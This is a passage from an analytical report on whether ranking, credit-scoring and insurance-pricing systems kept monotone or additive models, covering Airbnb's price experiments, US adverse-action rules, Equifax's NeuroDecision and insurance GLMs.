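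Airbnb's boosted trees were unconstrained, as far as the paper indicates, and so were the networks that replaced them, so Airbnb gave up no guarantee by switching. The team considered monotonicity only afterwards, when it wanted to correct a specific fault.

### Four ways to handle price

The follow-up paper, *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2020), reports that two hidden layers were enough for this problem. The team added more layers to the network and saw no gain. They then tried two techniques that help train very deep networks, followed by several specialized designs, but accuracy still did not improve.

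The team then looked for faults from the guests' point of view. For each search, they compared the price of the listing the guest booked with the median price of the results. Guests booked below the median much more often than above it, which suggested that the model ranked cheap listings too low. The team suspected that the network had not properly learned that guests prefer the cheaper of two otherwise equal homes.

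Their first remedy removed price from the network and gave it a separate term:

score = network(guest, search, listing without price) − tanh(w·P + b), where P = ln((1 + price) ÷ (1 + median price))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Training gave w = 0.33 and b = −0.9. Because w is positive, the score always falls as the price rises. If the median price were $100, the price term would contribute the following amounts.

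| Price | $50 | $100 | $200 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

Doubling the price from $100 to $200 lowers a listing's score by 0.13, whether the listing is a studio for one night or a villa for ten people over New Year. In an A/B test against the existing network, the model lowered the average price of search results by 5.7%, as intended, but bookings fell by 1.5%. The model also fitted its training data less well, which suggests that it was too rigid.

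The second remedy kept the guarantee but let price interact with the other inputs. The team called lattice networks, the interpolated tables developed at Google, an elegant solution, but decided against them because moving the whole system to lattices would have been a big challenge. Instead, they fed −P into their existing network, squared every weight on the paths from price to the output so that none could be negative, and used tanh in the hidden units. A separate part of the network, which did not receive price, had no restrictions. Bookings fell by 1.6%.

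For the third attempt, they gave up the guarantee and added a hint to training. Each training pair now had two labels, one for the listing that the guest booked and one for the cheaper listing. The network minimized a weighted sum of the two errors:

loss = α × booking loss + (1 − α) × price loss

The team lowered α as far as they could without reducing accuracy on past searches. In the live test, the average price fell by 3.3% and bookings fell by 0.67%. This loss had not shown up in the test on past searches because that test only reordered results the old model had already placed near the top. In live use, the new model could bring up cheap listings from the whole inventory.

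The team only then examined how price affected the original network's scores. They took the listings from one search, varied each listing's price while holding everything else fixed, and plotted the scores. The network had learned without any constraint to score listings lower as their price rose, and a random sample of other searches showed the same pattern.

The real fault was that the network had learned how guests trade price against quality in the places with the most bookings, and it applied the same trade-off everywhere. When the team split the price gap by city, they found it was much larger in less popular cities, many of them in developing markets. The network made little use of the search's details because both listings in a training pair come from the same search and so share them.

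The fourth design forced the network to use those details. One part, or "tower", turns the guest and the search into 100 numbers that represent an ideal listing. The other tower turns each actual listing into 100 numbers, and listings closer to the ideal rank higher. A lower price therefore does not always move a listing up. If the ideal price were $150, a $150 listing would be closer to it than a listing at either $100 or $200. This network raised bookings by 0.6%.

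| Design | Guaranteed to prefer lower prices? | Average price of results | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate price term | Yes | −5.7% | −1.5% |
| Monotone network | Yes | Similar to the first | −1.6% |
| Soft price hint | No | −3.3% | −0.67% |
| Two towers | No | −2.3% | +0.6% |

The two-tower design raised revenue by 0.75%, even though the results were cheaper on average. It also cut the delay on the slowest searches by a third, because the search tower runs only once per search instead of once per listing.

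With the new network, the score for most average listings still fell steadily as the price rose, but for high-quality listings, which usually ranked near the top anyway, it now peaked at a certain price. The network therefore violated monotonicity mainly in the results that guests were most likely to see. Haldar and colleagues interpret the peaks as the right price for a particular trip, but acknowledge that their analysis is not hard evidence for this.

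### Was the constraint false, or the test too narrow?

Haldar and colleagues conclude that monotonicity in price was too strict. Hardly anyone would choose to pay more for the same home, but the constraint applies to any two homes that look the same to the model. Guests also see photographs, read reviews and notice a sea view. If hosts charge more for qualities that the model's inputs miss, a higher price is evidence of a better home, and a model that must always lower a listing's score as its price rises cannot use that evidence. On this reading, the economic principle is true, but it does not hold for homes described only by the model's inputs. The curves are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

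A later finding in the same paper also weakens the case for the constraint. Guests tend to book whatever appears near the top, so a model trained on past bookings partly learns to copy the previous model's ranking. Airbnb's early models relied heavily on low prices because price was the easiest thing to learn, and later models kept favoring low prices as a result. When the team corrected for a listing's position on the page, bookings rose by another 0.7% and revenue by 1.8%. If the models already overestimated the appeal of low prices, pushing prices down further was bound to make the ranking worse.

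However, the monotone network's 1.6% loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because it combines the effect of the constraint with the effect of the particular method Airbnb used to impose it. Shallow networks with non-negative weights cannot represent every monotone function, and Airbnb's had only two hidden layers. A lattice network might have done better, but the team didn't test one. They also didn't test a two-tower network in which price could only lower the score. The two-tower network's 0.6% gain may have come mostly from better use of the search details, and a constrained version might have kept some of it.

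The test was also narrow, because it counted only bookings over a limited period. It did not measure whether guests later felt they had overpaid, or whether hosts would learn that raising a price can lift a listing's rank. Any benefit of the guarantee would probably have come from preventing these effects. But the paper contains no evidence of such harm, and the constrained models fitted even past bookings less well. The evidence therefore suggests that the constraint was false, rather than true but undervalued by the test, at least for listings with qualities the model could not see.

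### From click prediction to generative recommenders

Advertising platforms had a more direct reason to pursue accuracy. They commonly rank ads by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. An ad with a $2 bid and a 1% chance of a click earns an average of 2 cents each time it appears, while an ad with a $0.50 bid and a 5% chance earns 2.5 cents. If the model predicts 3% for the second ad instead of 5%, the platform shows the less valuable ad.

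The early models were logistic regressions. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes Google's, which learned continuously from a stream of new data. It could have billions of inputs, of which only a few hundred applied to any one ad. The model was additive on the log-odds scale, like a credit scorecard, but nobody could read billions of weights, and there was no natural reason to expect an input such as a particular word in a search to raise or lower the prediction. Google used the additive form because it was fast and could handle so many inputs.

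Logistic regression cannot find interactions by itself, so engineers had to supply them as extra inputs. He, Pan and colleagues automated this with boosted trees in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014). They ran each ad through the trees, noted which leaf it reached in each, and gave those leaves to a logistic regression as yes-or-no inputs. The combination did more than 3% better than either method alone. One of Airbnb's intermediate models also fed tree leaves into a neural network.

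Cheng, Koc and colleagues (2016), in *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems*, compared a deep neural network in Google's app store with a "wide" logistic regression that used hand-made combinations of inputs. In a three-week live test, the deep network increased app installations by 2.9% over the wide model, even though its AUC on past data was slightly lower (0.722 against 0.726). A model combining the two increased installations by 3.9% over the wide model.

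Facebook's *Deep Learning Recommendation Model* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) shows the design that became common. The system looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user, item or category. It multiplies these lists in pairs to capture interactions and passes the results to a neural network. The numbers in an embedding have no stated meaning, so there is little to apply a monotonicity rule to.

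Since 2024, several platforms have replaced such models with generative recommenders, which treat a person's past actions as a sequence and predict what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's version, with 1.5 trillion parameters, improved the main measure in live tests by 12.4%. The Chinese video company Kuaishou used one model to generate recommendations directly, instead of using separate stages to find and rank videos. Its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports that the time people spent in its two apps rose by 0.54% and 1.24%. The 2026 advertising test on the open web, which added information from a user foundation model, is part of the same trend.

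These percentages are not comparable, because each company chose its own measure and starting point. Companies also publish successes more readily than failures, and Haldar and colleagues remark that their failed attempts outnumbered their successful ones. The comparisons show that larger and more flexible models beat their predecessors, but none included a monotone version of the new model, so they don't show how much a guarantee would have reduced performance.

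### Why additivity is costly in ranking

A purely additive search model scores each listing by summing separate terms for the search and the listing. The search terms, such as the city or the number of guests, add the same amount to every listing in the results, so they cannot affect the order. Such a model at Airbnb would rank homes by the same trade-off between price and quality in Moscow and in Paris.

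Researchers at Google addressed this problem in 2021. In *Interpretable Ranking with Generalized Additive Models*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues let the search determine how much each curve counts:

score = Σ wⱼ(search) × fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is an input that describes the item, such as its distance from the user, and fⱼ is the shape function that a small neural network learns for that input. The weight wⱼ depends on the search, so distance could have a larger weight on a phone than on a desktop computer. Within any one search, the score is still additive. On three datasets, these models ranked results better than earlier additive models.

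The paper shows that some Google researchers were still interested in constrained models after deep learning arrived. Its main comparison was with other additive models, so it does not show that additive rankers can match unconstrained ones. The curves in its model also need not be monotone.

Google's web search formula avoids the same weakness in another way. Many of its signals, such as how well a page matches the topic of a search, depend on both the search and the page. These signals already capture the interactions, so the formula only has to add the signals. This works as long as engineers can keep inventing good signals. Kim recalled that measuring topic relevance alone took years of continuous work. Airbnb's team welcomed the network partly because they no longer had to design such inputs by hand.

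### What an A/B test rewards

Airbnb launched a new model if it brought a statistically significant increase in bookings. A rule of this kind favours large platforms with many users, because small gains are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a relative change of δ in a booking rate of p, a test needs roughly this many users in each group:

n = 16 × (1 − p) ÷ (p × δ²)

If 5% of users book, detecting a gain of 0.6% takes about 8.4 million users per group. A small company cannot run such a test and might reasonably prefer a simpler model. At a large company, twenty launches that each add 0.6% together raise bookings by almost 13%.

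An A/B test can easily measure the bookings lost by imposing a guarantee, but not those saved by preventing faults, unless the faults are common. If an unconstrained model sometimes ranks a listing absurdly, and this drives away one in every 10,000 guests who would have booked, bookings fall by 0.01%. Detecting that would take about 30 billion users per group, several times the world's population. A constraint that reduces bookings by 1.5%, as Airbnb's first one did, can be detected with 1.4 million users per group. When faults are common, ordinary training will usually have removed many of them already, as it had with price at Airbnb.

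What a test measures matters as much as its size. Airbnb trained a network to predict both bookings and long visits to a listing's page. In a live test, long visits rose by a large margin but bookings did not change. A company that earned money from attention would have launched that model. Airbnb's team found that people also linger over homes that are too expensive, oddly described or funny.

*When to use a machine learned vs. score-based search ranker*, published in Towards Data Science, recommends that a new search engine start with a hand-tuned formula and switch to a learned model once small gains in relevance matter more than everything else. Google's web search reached that point long ago but kept its hand-made signals, partly because it did not judge changes by clicks alone. Its main measure of quality comes from about 16,000 human raters, supplemented by live experiments. Nayak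 said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because clicks are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to what helps users.

Google also had to answer for individual results. Nayak recalled reports that a search for whether the Holocaust happened returned a Holocaust denier's page at the top. One such result hardly changes an average over billions of searches, but it can become international news within a day, and engineers then need to know which signal to change.

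## Did credit scoring give up constrained models?

As far as the public evidence shows, credit scoring has mostly not given up constrained models. Some lenders have moved from additive scorecards to boosted trees or neural networks, but many of these newer models keep a monotonicity constraint. One reason is that US lenders have to explain each refusal, and a monotone score makes the reasons easier to compute and less likely to mislead. US law doesn't require monotonicity, however. Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell constrained models.

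### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

Two federal laws apply. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B contains its detailed rules. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers the use of credit reports, the files on borrowers that companies such as Equifax sell to lenders.

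Under Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. It cannot just cite its internal policies or a score below the cut-off, according to the rule as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*.

Under the official commentary on the regulation, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice has to include it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help. The lender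 doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough without adding that the period was too short.

The FCRA separately requires a lender to name the company that supplied a credit report if the report contributed to the refusal, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors do not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and not the lender's decision. For example, heavy card use may have lowered an applicant's score, while the lender refused the loan mainly because the applicant had just changed jobs.

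None of these rules prescribes a type of model. In *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts*, Turner and McBurnett (2019) quote the Federal Reserve's view that Regulation B "neither requires nor endorses any particular method of credit analysis". Turner and McBurnett, who worked at Equifax, write that the industry still interpreted the rules as requiring models in which every input has an understandable effect, and so built logistic regressions.

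### How to compute reasons from a monotone score

For a scorecard, the lender subtracts the applicant's points for each input from the best possible points. A model with interactions has no fixed points per input, so it needs another method. Turner and McBurnett (2021), in *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment*, a patent that belongs to Equifax, describe one for monotone neural networks:

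1. Set every input to its best value and compute the score. Because the score is monotone, the best value is always at one end of the input's range.
2. Replace one of these best values with the applicant's actual value, and record how far the score falls.
3. Restore the best value and do the same for each of the other inputs.
4. Rank the inputs by the size of the fall and report the largest ones.

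Write b for the list of best values and a for the applicant's values. The fall for input i is

dᵢ = f(b) − f(b with aᵢ in place of bᵢ).

Monotonicity guarantees that no dᵢ is negative and that moving any input towards its best value will not lower the applicant's score, whatever the other inputs are.

Monotonicity does not settle which reason for a low score comes first. Suppose the best possible score is 700. Heavy card use alone lowers it by 60 points and a missed payment alone lowers it by 50, but together they lower it by only 70, because both are often signs of the same money trouble. A short credit history always lowers it by another 30. This score is monotone, and an applicant with all three problems gets 600.

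| Factor | Fall from the best score | Gain if the applicant fixes only this |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy card use | 60 | 20 |
| Missed payment | 50 | 10 |
| Short credit history | 30 | 30 |

The patent's method ranks card use first and credit history last. But if the cut-off is 630, a longer credit history is the only single change that would get this applicant the loan. Each column correctly answers a different question, and Regulation B is unclear about which one to use.

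The commentary describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and the other compares it with the average among all applicants. Neither uses the best possible value, but a lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar. On the scorecard described earlier, the applicant got −15 points for credit use and −14 for a late payment, which were 41 and 22 points below the best. If people who only just passed averaged −10 and 2 points on these factors, the shortfalls would be 5 and 16, and the late payment would rank first instead of credit use.

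Both of the commentary's methods require each factor to have its own score, as in a scorecard. A lender whose model includes interactions must rely on the general permission for similar methods. The rules therefore allow such models but are easier to apply to additive ones, and this difference may have helped scorecards survive.

### When an unconstrained model gives a misleading reason

The two-tree loan model from the start of the report shows what can go wrong. It gave an applicant with two missed payments a score of 620 at an income of $55,000 but 570 at $65,000, and the cut-off was 600. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant who earns $65,000 and finds the reasons by changing one input at a time to its best value for that person. Fewer missed payments would add 100 points and a lower income would add 50, so the notice would list "missed payments" and "income".

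A raise would leave the score at 570, while a pay cut to $55,000 would get the loan approved. Yet almost anyone would take the second reason to mean that their income was too low. The notice would still count as accurate under Regulation B, because it would name the right factors and the lender would not have to state the direction of the effect.

The method designed for monotone scores would fail differently. It would treat the highest income as the best, and without missed payments the score is 670 at both $65,000 and the highest income. Income would therefore appear to have no effect, and the notice would omit it, even though the same person would have received the loan with an income of $55,000.

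A monotonicity constraint would have prevented the faulty refusal as well as the faulty explanation.

### The monotone networks of Equifax and FICO

Equifax introduced its monotone network, NeuroDecision, at a credit scoring conference in 2015 and filed its first patent application that year. It received one patent in 2018 and another, which describes the method above, in 2021. Monotone networks already existed, and the 2021 patent cites Joseph Sill's work on them. The patent's main claim covers a monotone network combined with software that computes the reasons and sends them to a user.

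NeuroDecision is a variant of the network with non-negative weights that allows individual weights to be negative, as long as the product of the weights along each path from an input to the output is not. According to Equifax's 2019 conference presentation *Explainable AI in Practice*, developers first fit an unconstrained network loosely, then add a penalty on negative paths and tune it until none remain.

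The penalty alone is not proof, but the finished network is easy to check. One can multiply the layers' weight matrices together, first as they are and then with every minus sign removed. The two results agree for every input exactly when there are no negative paths. This check is much faster than a solver, but it rejects some networks that a solver could certify.

FICO, the company behind the FICO score, uses a closely related rule. FICO's *Trusted AI* explains that each input, hidden unit and output has a polarity of +1, −1 or 0. Weights must be positive between units with the same polarity and negative between units with opposite polarities, while an input with a polarity of 0 is unconstrained. In FICO's example, the ratio of a customer's payment to the balance owed has a weight of −2.2 into a hidden unit, which has a weight of −1.7 into the credit score. The product is 3.74, so a higher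 payment ratio raises the score along this path.

FICO also claims that its training "guarantees the best fit model", which is too strong. Training by small steps can end at a good solution rather than the best one, with or without constraints.

Equifax's 2019 presentation also describes how developers handle inputs that don't affect risk in a single direction. Among the British borrowers in its example, default risk was lowest when people used about 10% of their card limits, and higher below and above that. The developers therefore split card use into two inputs, min(use, 10) and max(use, 10). Someone who uses 3% of their limits gets the values 3 and 10, and someone who uses 40% gets 10 and 40. Risk can then fall as the first input increases and rise as the second increases. The network is monotone in both inputs but not in card use itself.

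Categories such as "private tenant" and "living with parents" have no natural order. Equifax orders them using a logistic regression and applies that order to every applicant. The network can still vary the size of the differences between categories, but it can't learn, for instance, that living with parents is a good sign at 22 and a bad one at 50.

### Equifax's results in Britain and Spain

The 2019 presentation compares NeuroDecision with production scorecards on two groups of British credit applicants, prime (88,000 records) and subprime (61,000 records). Equifax reported the Gini coefficient (2 × AUC − 1), multiplied by 100. "Same period" means records that the developers held out from training, and "later period" means more recent applications. Regularization is a general technique that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns.

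| Model | Prime, same period | Prime, later period | Subprime, same period | Subprime, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scorecard | 56.20 | 55.80 | 31.50 | 32.86 |
| Unconstrained network | 55.15 | 55.40 | 30.41 | 31.05 |
| NeuroDecision without regularization | 55.17 | 56.43 | 34.19 | 30.45 |
| NeuroDecision with regularization | 56.38 | 56.49 | 34.19 | 30.45 |

On later prime applications, the regularized monotone network beat the scorecard by 0.69 Gini points, or about 0.003 in AUC. Some of this small gain may come from the network having more inputs, 46 compared with the scorecard's 19. On later subprime applications, the network did clearly worse than the scorecard.

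In its summary, Equifax highlights the 8.5% gain on subprime records from the same period and warns that the later subprime results may be unreliable. But testing on later records is closer to how a lender would use the model. Together, the two subprime tests don't show which model is better.

The unconstrained network did worse than the scorecard in all four tests, even though it fit the training records best. Equifax concludes that the constraints help a network generalize. Without regularization, adding the constraint raised the Gini from 55.40 to 56.43 on prime applications from the later period, but lowered it from 31.05 to 30.45 on subprime applications from that period. Equifax reported no results for an unconstrained network with regularization, which might have done better than the one it tested.

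The second project ran in Spain's regulatory sandbox, where companies test financial products under official supervision. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) describes six months of work that ended in March 2022. Banco Sabadell provided three years of records on pre-approved consumer loans, and the Bank of Spain supervised. Equifax trained several models to predict default within 12 months and compared them with logistic regression on loans from a later period.

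| Model | Monotone? | Improvement over logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 3.5% |
| XGBoost with constraints | Yes | 2.6% |
| NeuroDecision | Yes | 2.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | No | 1.9% |
| Random forest | No | 1.3% |

The constraint reduced XGBoost's performance by about 0.9%, which is similar to Koklev's results on public loan and credit card data, but did not reduce the neural network's performance. Equifax does not specify the measure behind these percentages, so they are hard to compare with other results, because a relative gain looks larger in Gini than in AUC.

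Equifax also states that NeuroDecision reduced the refusal rate by 25% while keeping risk within the bank's limits. That is a surprisingly large effect for a 2% improvement, and the presentation does not include the calculation. The reduction depends heavily on the cut-off and on how much risk the bank accepts, so it may not be typical.

The more useful finding is that the unconstrained models sometimes gave borrowers better scores for having spent more days in default. The data came from a real bank, so such faults aren't confined to invented examples or small public datasets. Equifax quotes the conclusion of the Bank of Spain, a supervisor, that monotone machine learning "can represent an advantage for financial entities" as an alternative to logistic regression. This encourages lenders to use monotone models but doesn't forbid unconstrained ones.

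Equifax's claim that monotone models are "always explainable" is too strong. A monotone model scored the applicant with three problems, and two reasonable methods still disagreed about the main reason for the refusal.

### A looser guarantee for correlated inputs

Equifax has also developed a way to relax its own constraint. In their 2019 paper, Turner and McBurnett argue that the usual reason codes are calculated as if each input could change alone, though many credit inputs move together. This can hide the most important problem. If four inputs measure late payments and each lowers a score by 15 points, late payments lower it by 60 points in all, but a short credit history that lowers it by 20 points would still be listed first.

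Correlation also makes the weights unstable. Turner and McBurnett simulated two closely related inputs that had equal effects on an outcome. In one of five samples, logistic regression gave the first input a weight with the wrong sign. The sum of the two standardized weights was much steadier, between 0.147 and 0.187. A scorecard developer would normally delete an input with the wrong sign and lose whatever extra information it carried.

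Their alternative groups related inputs into concepts, such as late payment, by factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated measurements. The model can use all the inputs, and only the total effect of each concept has to go in the right direction:

effect of a concept = Σ (effect of input i on the score) × (how strongly input i moves with the concept)

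Suppose the score rises 3 points for each standard deviation increase in payments 30 days late, and falls 15 points for each standard deviation increase in payments 60 days late. If these inputs move with the concept of late payment at strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, the total effect is 0.9 × 3 − 0.8 × 15 = −9.3. More late payment lowers the score overall, so the model passes.

But a borrower whose 30-day count rises while the 60-day count stays the same gains points. Turner and McBurnett accept such wrong signs on single inputs, and suggest using the method to loosen the constraints on NeuroDecision as well. They also write that consumers who act rationally on the reasons "will always improve their credit score". In this example, that is true of someone who reduces both kinds of late payment in the usual proportion, but not of someone who avoids only the 30-day ones. The looser model no longer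 guarantees that improving a single input will never lower the score.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011, two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued guidance on the risk that a bank's models are wrong or that the bank misuses them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance, best known as SR 11-7, in 2017. In response, banks invested heavily in regular validation, documentation and separate review teams, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Industry feedback and OCC comments suggested that people were applying the guidance more rigidly than the agencies had intended.

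The three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the earlier threshold was $1 billion. It sets no "enforceable standards", and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for not following it. The agencies can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

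The new guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. It still covers other AI models, including boosted-tree and neural-network credit scores, but not a language model that reads loan applications.

SR 26-2 does not require models to be monotone or additive. It treats complexity as a source of risk, which gives banks some reason to prefer simple models. But it accepts that, for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than examining the theory behind the design. A bank could use this to defend an unconstrained model without any proof about its behavior. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

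On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. The agency uses the term for AI in general, following a recent executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework covers credit decisions but creates no new requirements. Among other things, it suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A monotonicity guarantee can prevent this kind of fault, which an average can hide, but the framework leaves the method to the bank.

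Banks typically comply closely with guidance documents such as the OCC framework, according to the Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). The move to less detailed guidance in 2026 could therefore affect what banks do, even though neither the old nor the new version was legally binding.

### Withdrawn circulars and delayed EU rules

The CFPB published two circulars on how lenders should explain refusals, one on complex algorithms (2022-03) and one on the use of its sample forms (2023-03). It withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the first, as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau had made clear that a lender could not excuse a missing explanation by saying that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand.

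The withdrawal did not change ECOA or Regulation B. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once because it no longer wanted to issue guidance in general, and its notice did not dispute what any of them contained, as NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out. A lender with an opaque model still has to give specific and accurate reasons, but it no longer has a clear statement of how the bureau would treat opacity as an excuse.

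From January 1, 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, to show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan, and to let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). These duties concern the data and do not restrict the form of the model. An applicant could verify that the bank had the right income on file and still not know that a higher income had lowered the score.

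The EU's AI Act treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). The resulting duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The European Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026), and it took effect on July 27 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties for credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Lenders' current choices of model therefore can't yet be a response to duties in force, though some lenders may be preparing for them.

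### What lenders use

There is too little public evidence to estimate what share of lenders use each kind of model. In 2019, Turner and McBurnett described logistic regression scorecards as "entrenched" in credit scoring. They were selling an alternative, so they had a reason to portray the industry as old-fashioned. But the production models in Equifax's British tests were logistic scorecards, with only 19 and 13 inputs.

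Tan's 2026 paper on governed credit scoring instead calls monotone boosted trees the de facto standard. The two descriptions are seven years apart and may refer to different lenders. A large online lender can switch to boosted trees more easily than a small bank that buys its scorecard from a vendor. Neither source includes a count of models in use, so they don't establish that one type has replaced the other.

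Monotone networks are also in commercial use. Equifax's *Explainable AI for Credit Scoring* states that the company's One Score in Australia runs on NeuroDecision and that the same network produces both the score and the reasons for it. This example covers one score from one bureau and doesn't show how many Australian lenders rely on it.

The evidence on unconstrained models is weakest. Equifax tested them only for comparison with its own product, and companies that sell constrained models have little reason to publicize lenders who don't use them. Some lenders may well use unconstrained models with post hoc explanations.

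To settle this, a survey would need to ask lenders which model inputs have constraints, and whether they use the model to make the final decision or only to add information to a scorecard. Asking only whether they use machine learning would not help, because a lender with monotone XGBoost and one with ordinary XGBoost would both answer yes. The survey would also have to ask about each use separately, since a bank could use a scorecard to approve loans and an unconstrained model to choose who receives offers.

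### Law, habit or low cost?

Lenders probably kept constraints for three reasons: law, habit, and low cost. The law required them to explain refusals, and they were used to doing this with models in which each input could move the score only in a sensible direction. The habit was easy to keep because the constraints cost them little. If monotonicity had cut lenders' profits as visibly as it cut bookings at Airbnb, more of them would presumably have looked for another way to explain refusals.

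The relative importance of the three is harder to establish. The best evidence would come from similar lenders under lighter rules, but Britain, Spain and Australia are poor comparisons. Under European banking guidelines, for example, lenders are expected to understand the models they use. Equifax's work in these countries suggests that Regulation B is not the only source of interest in monotone models, but the company may just have been trying to sell an existing product in more places.

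Factoring, in which a company sells its unpaid invoices for immediate cash, may offer a better comparison within the United States. The buyer has to judge the risk of non-payment, as a lender does, but Regulation B doesn't cover factoring and so doesn't require the buyer to explain a refusal. If factoring firms also use monotone models, the duty to give reasons can't be the whole explanation. If they don't, the law may matter, but so may the loss of accuracy, because factoring firms assess businesses and in Koklev's experiments monotonicity reduced accuracy most on company bankruptcies. A fair test would have to compare firms whose models lose about the same amount of accuracy under the constraint.

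In 2025 and 2026, US agencies withdrew or loosened much of their guidance, but the legal duty to give accurate reasons stayed the same. This offers another test of why large banks use monotone models. If they now replace these models with unconstrained ones, pressure from supervisors was probably important. If they keep them, the statute, habit or low cost is a more likely explanation. It is too early to tell, since SR 26-2 dates only from April 2026 and banks often take years to replace a credit model.

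## Did insurance pricing give up additive models?

Published sources suggest that insurers still mostly use additive models to set the price itself. Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck (2026), in *Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?*, report that insurers typically price with generalized linear models (GLMs) or generalized additive models. Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2023), in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, call the GLM the industry standard. These are experts' descriptions, not counts of models in use. More flexible models often predict claims slightly better, but an insurer can use them to find patterns and then build those patterns into an additive pricing model.

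### How a GLM sets a premium

An insurer starts from the expected cost of claims, which it splits into two parts:

expected cost per year = expected number of claims per year × average cost of a claim

Actuaries usually fit one GLM to how often policyholders claim (frequency) and another to how much each claim costs (severity). All policies provide data on frequency, but only those with a claim provide data on severity. The French motor data that Holvoet and colleagues used has 668,897 records for frequency and 24,944 for severity.

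Both GLMs use a log link, so the contributions of a policy's characteristics add up to the logarithm of the prediction:

ln(frequency) = b + c₁ + c₂ + …

Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product. For example, a contribution of 0.47 for young drivers becomes a factor of e^0.47, or 1.60. The hypothetical policy below shows the whole calculation.

| | Frequency | Severity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
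| Base level | 0.05 claims a year | $2,000 | $100 |
| Driver aged 22 | × 1.60 | × 1.10 | × 1.76 |
| Lives in a city | × 1.30 | × 0.95 | × 1.235 |
| Powerful car | × 1.10 | × 1.20 | × 1.32 |
| No claims in three years | × 0.80 | × 1.00 | × 0.80 |
| Result | 0.0915 claims a year | $2,508 | $229.53 |

If 30% of each premium goes to expenses and profit, the insurer charges $229.53 ÷ 0.70, or about $328.

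A fuller price table might have 10 age bands, 8 zones, 6 groups of cars and 5 levels of claims history. That makes 2,400 kinds of policy, but only 29 factors and a base rate are needed to price them all. The insurer can file those 30 numbers with a regulator, who can recompute any quote with a calculator. A programmer can implement the table by looking up the factors and multiplying them by the base rate.

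As with a scorecard, comparing neighbouring factors is enough to check a direction for every kind of policy. The comparisons must use factors that combine frequency and severity, because a characteristic can raise frequency but lower severity, as living in a city does here.

Insurers do not want predictions to be monotone in every input. In the Belgian and French data, predicted claim frequency fell with age for most drivers and rose again among the oldest. But actuaries and regulators often do require monotonicity, as Richman (2026) notes in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*.

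Like any additive model, the table misses interactions. If young drivers are especially dangerous in powerful cars, someone has to notice and add a factor for that combination.

### What US regulators ask for

Each US state regulates its own insurance prices. Insurers generally file their rates and rating factors with the state. For car insurance, some states require approval before the rates can be used, while others let insurers use them as soon as they file. State laws typically forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. These standards apply to the prices and do not specify a type of model.

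In December 2020, a committee of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted guidance on reviewing the models that insurers use to justify rates, JD Supra reported. NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models White Paper* addresses how regulators can determine whether such models comply with state law. Its original checklist covers information a reviewer may want about a GLM. NAIC warns that some items may not apply to other models, which do not all produce p-values, a standard measure of how easily chance could explain an effect.

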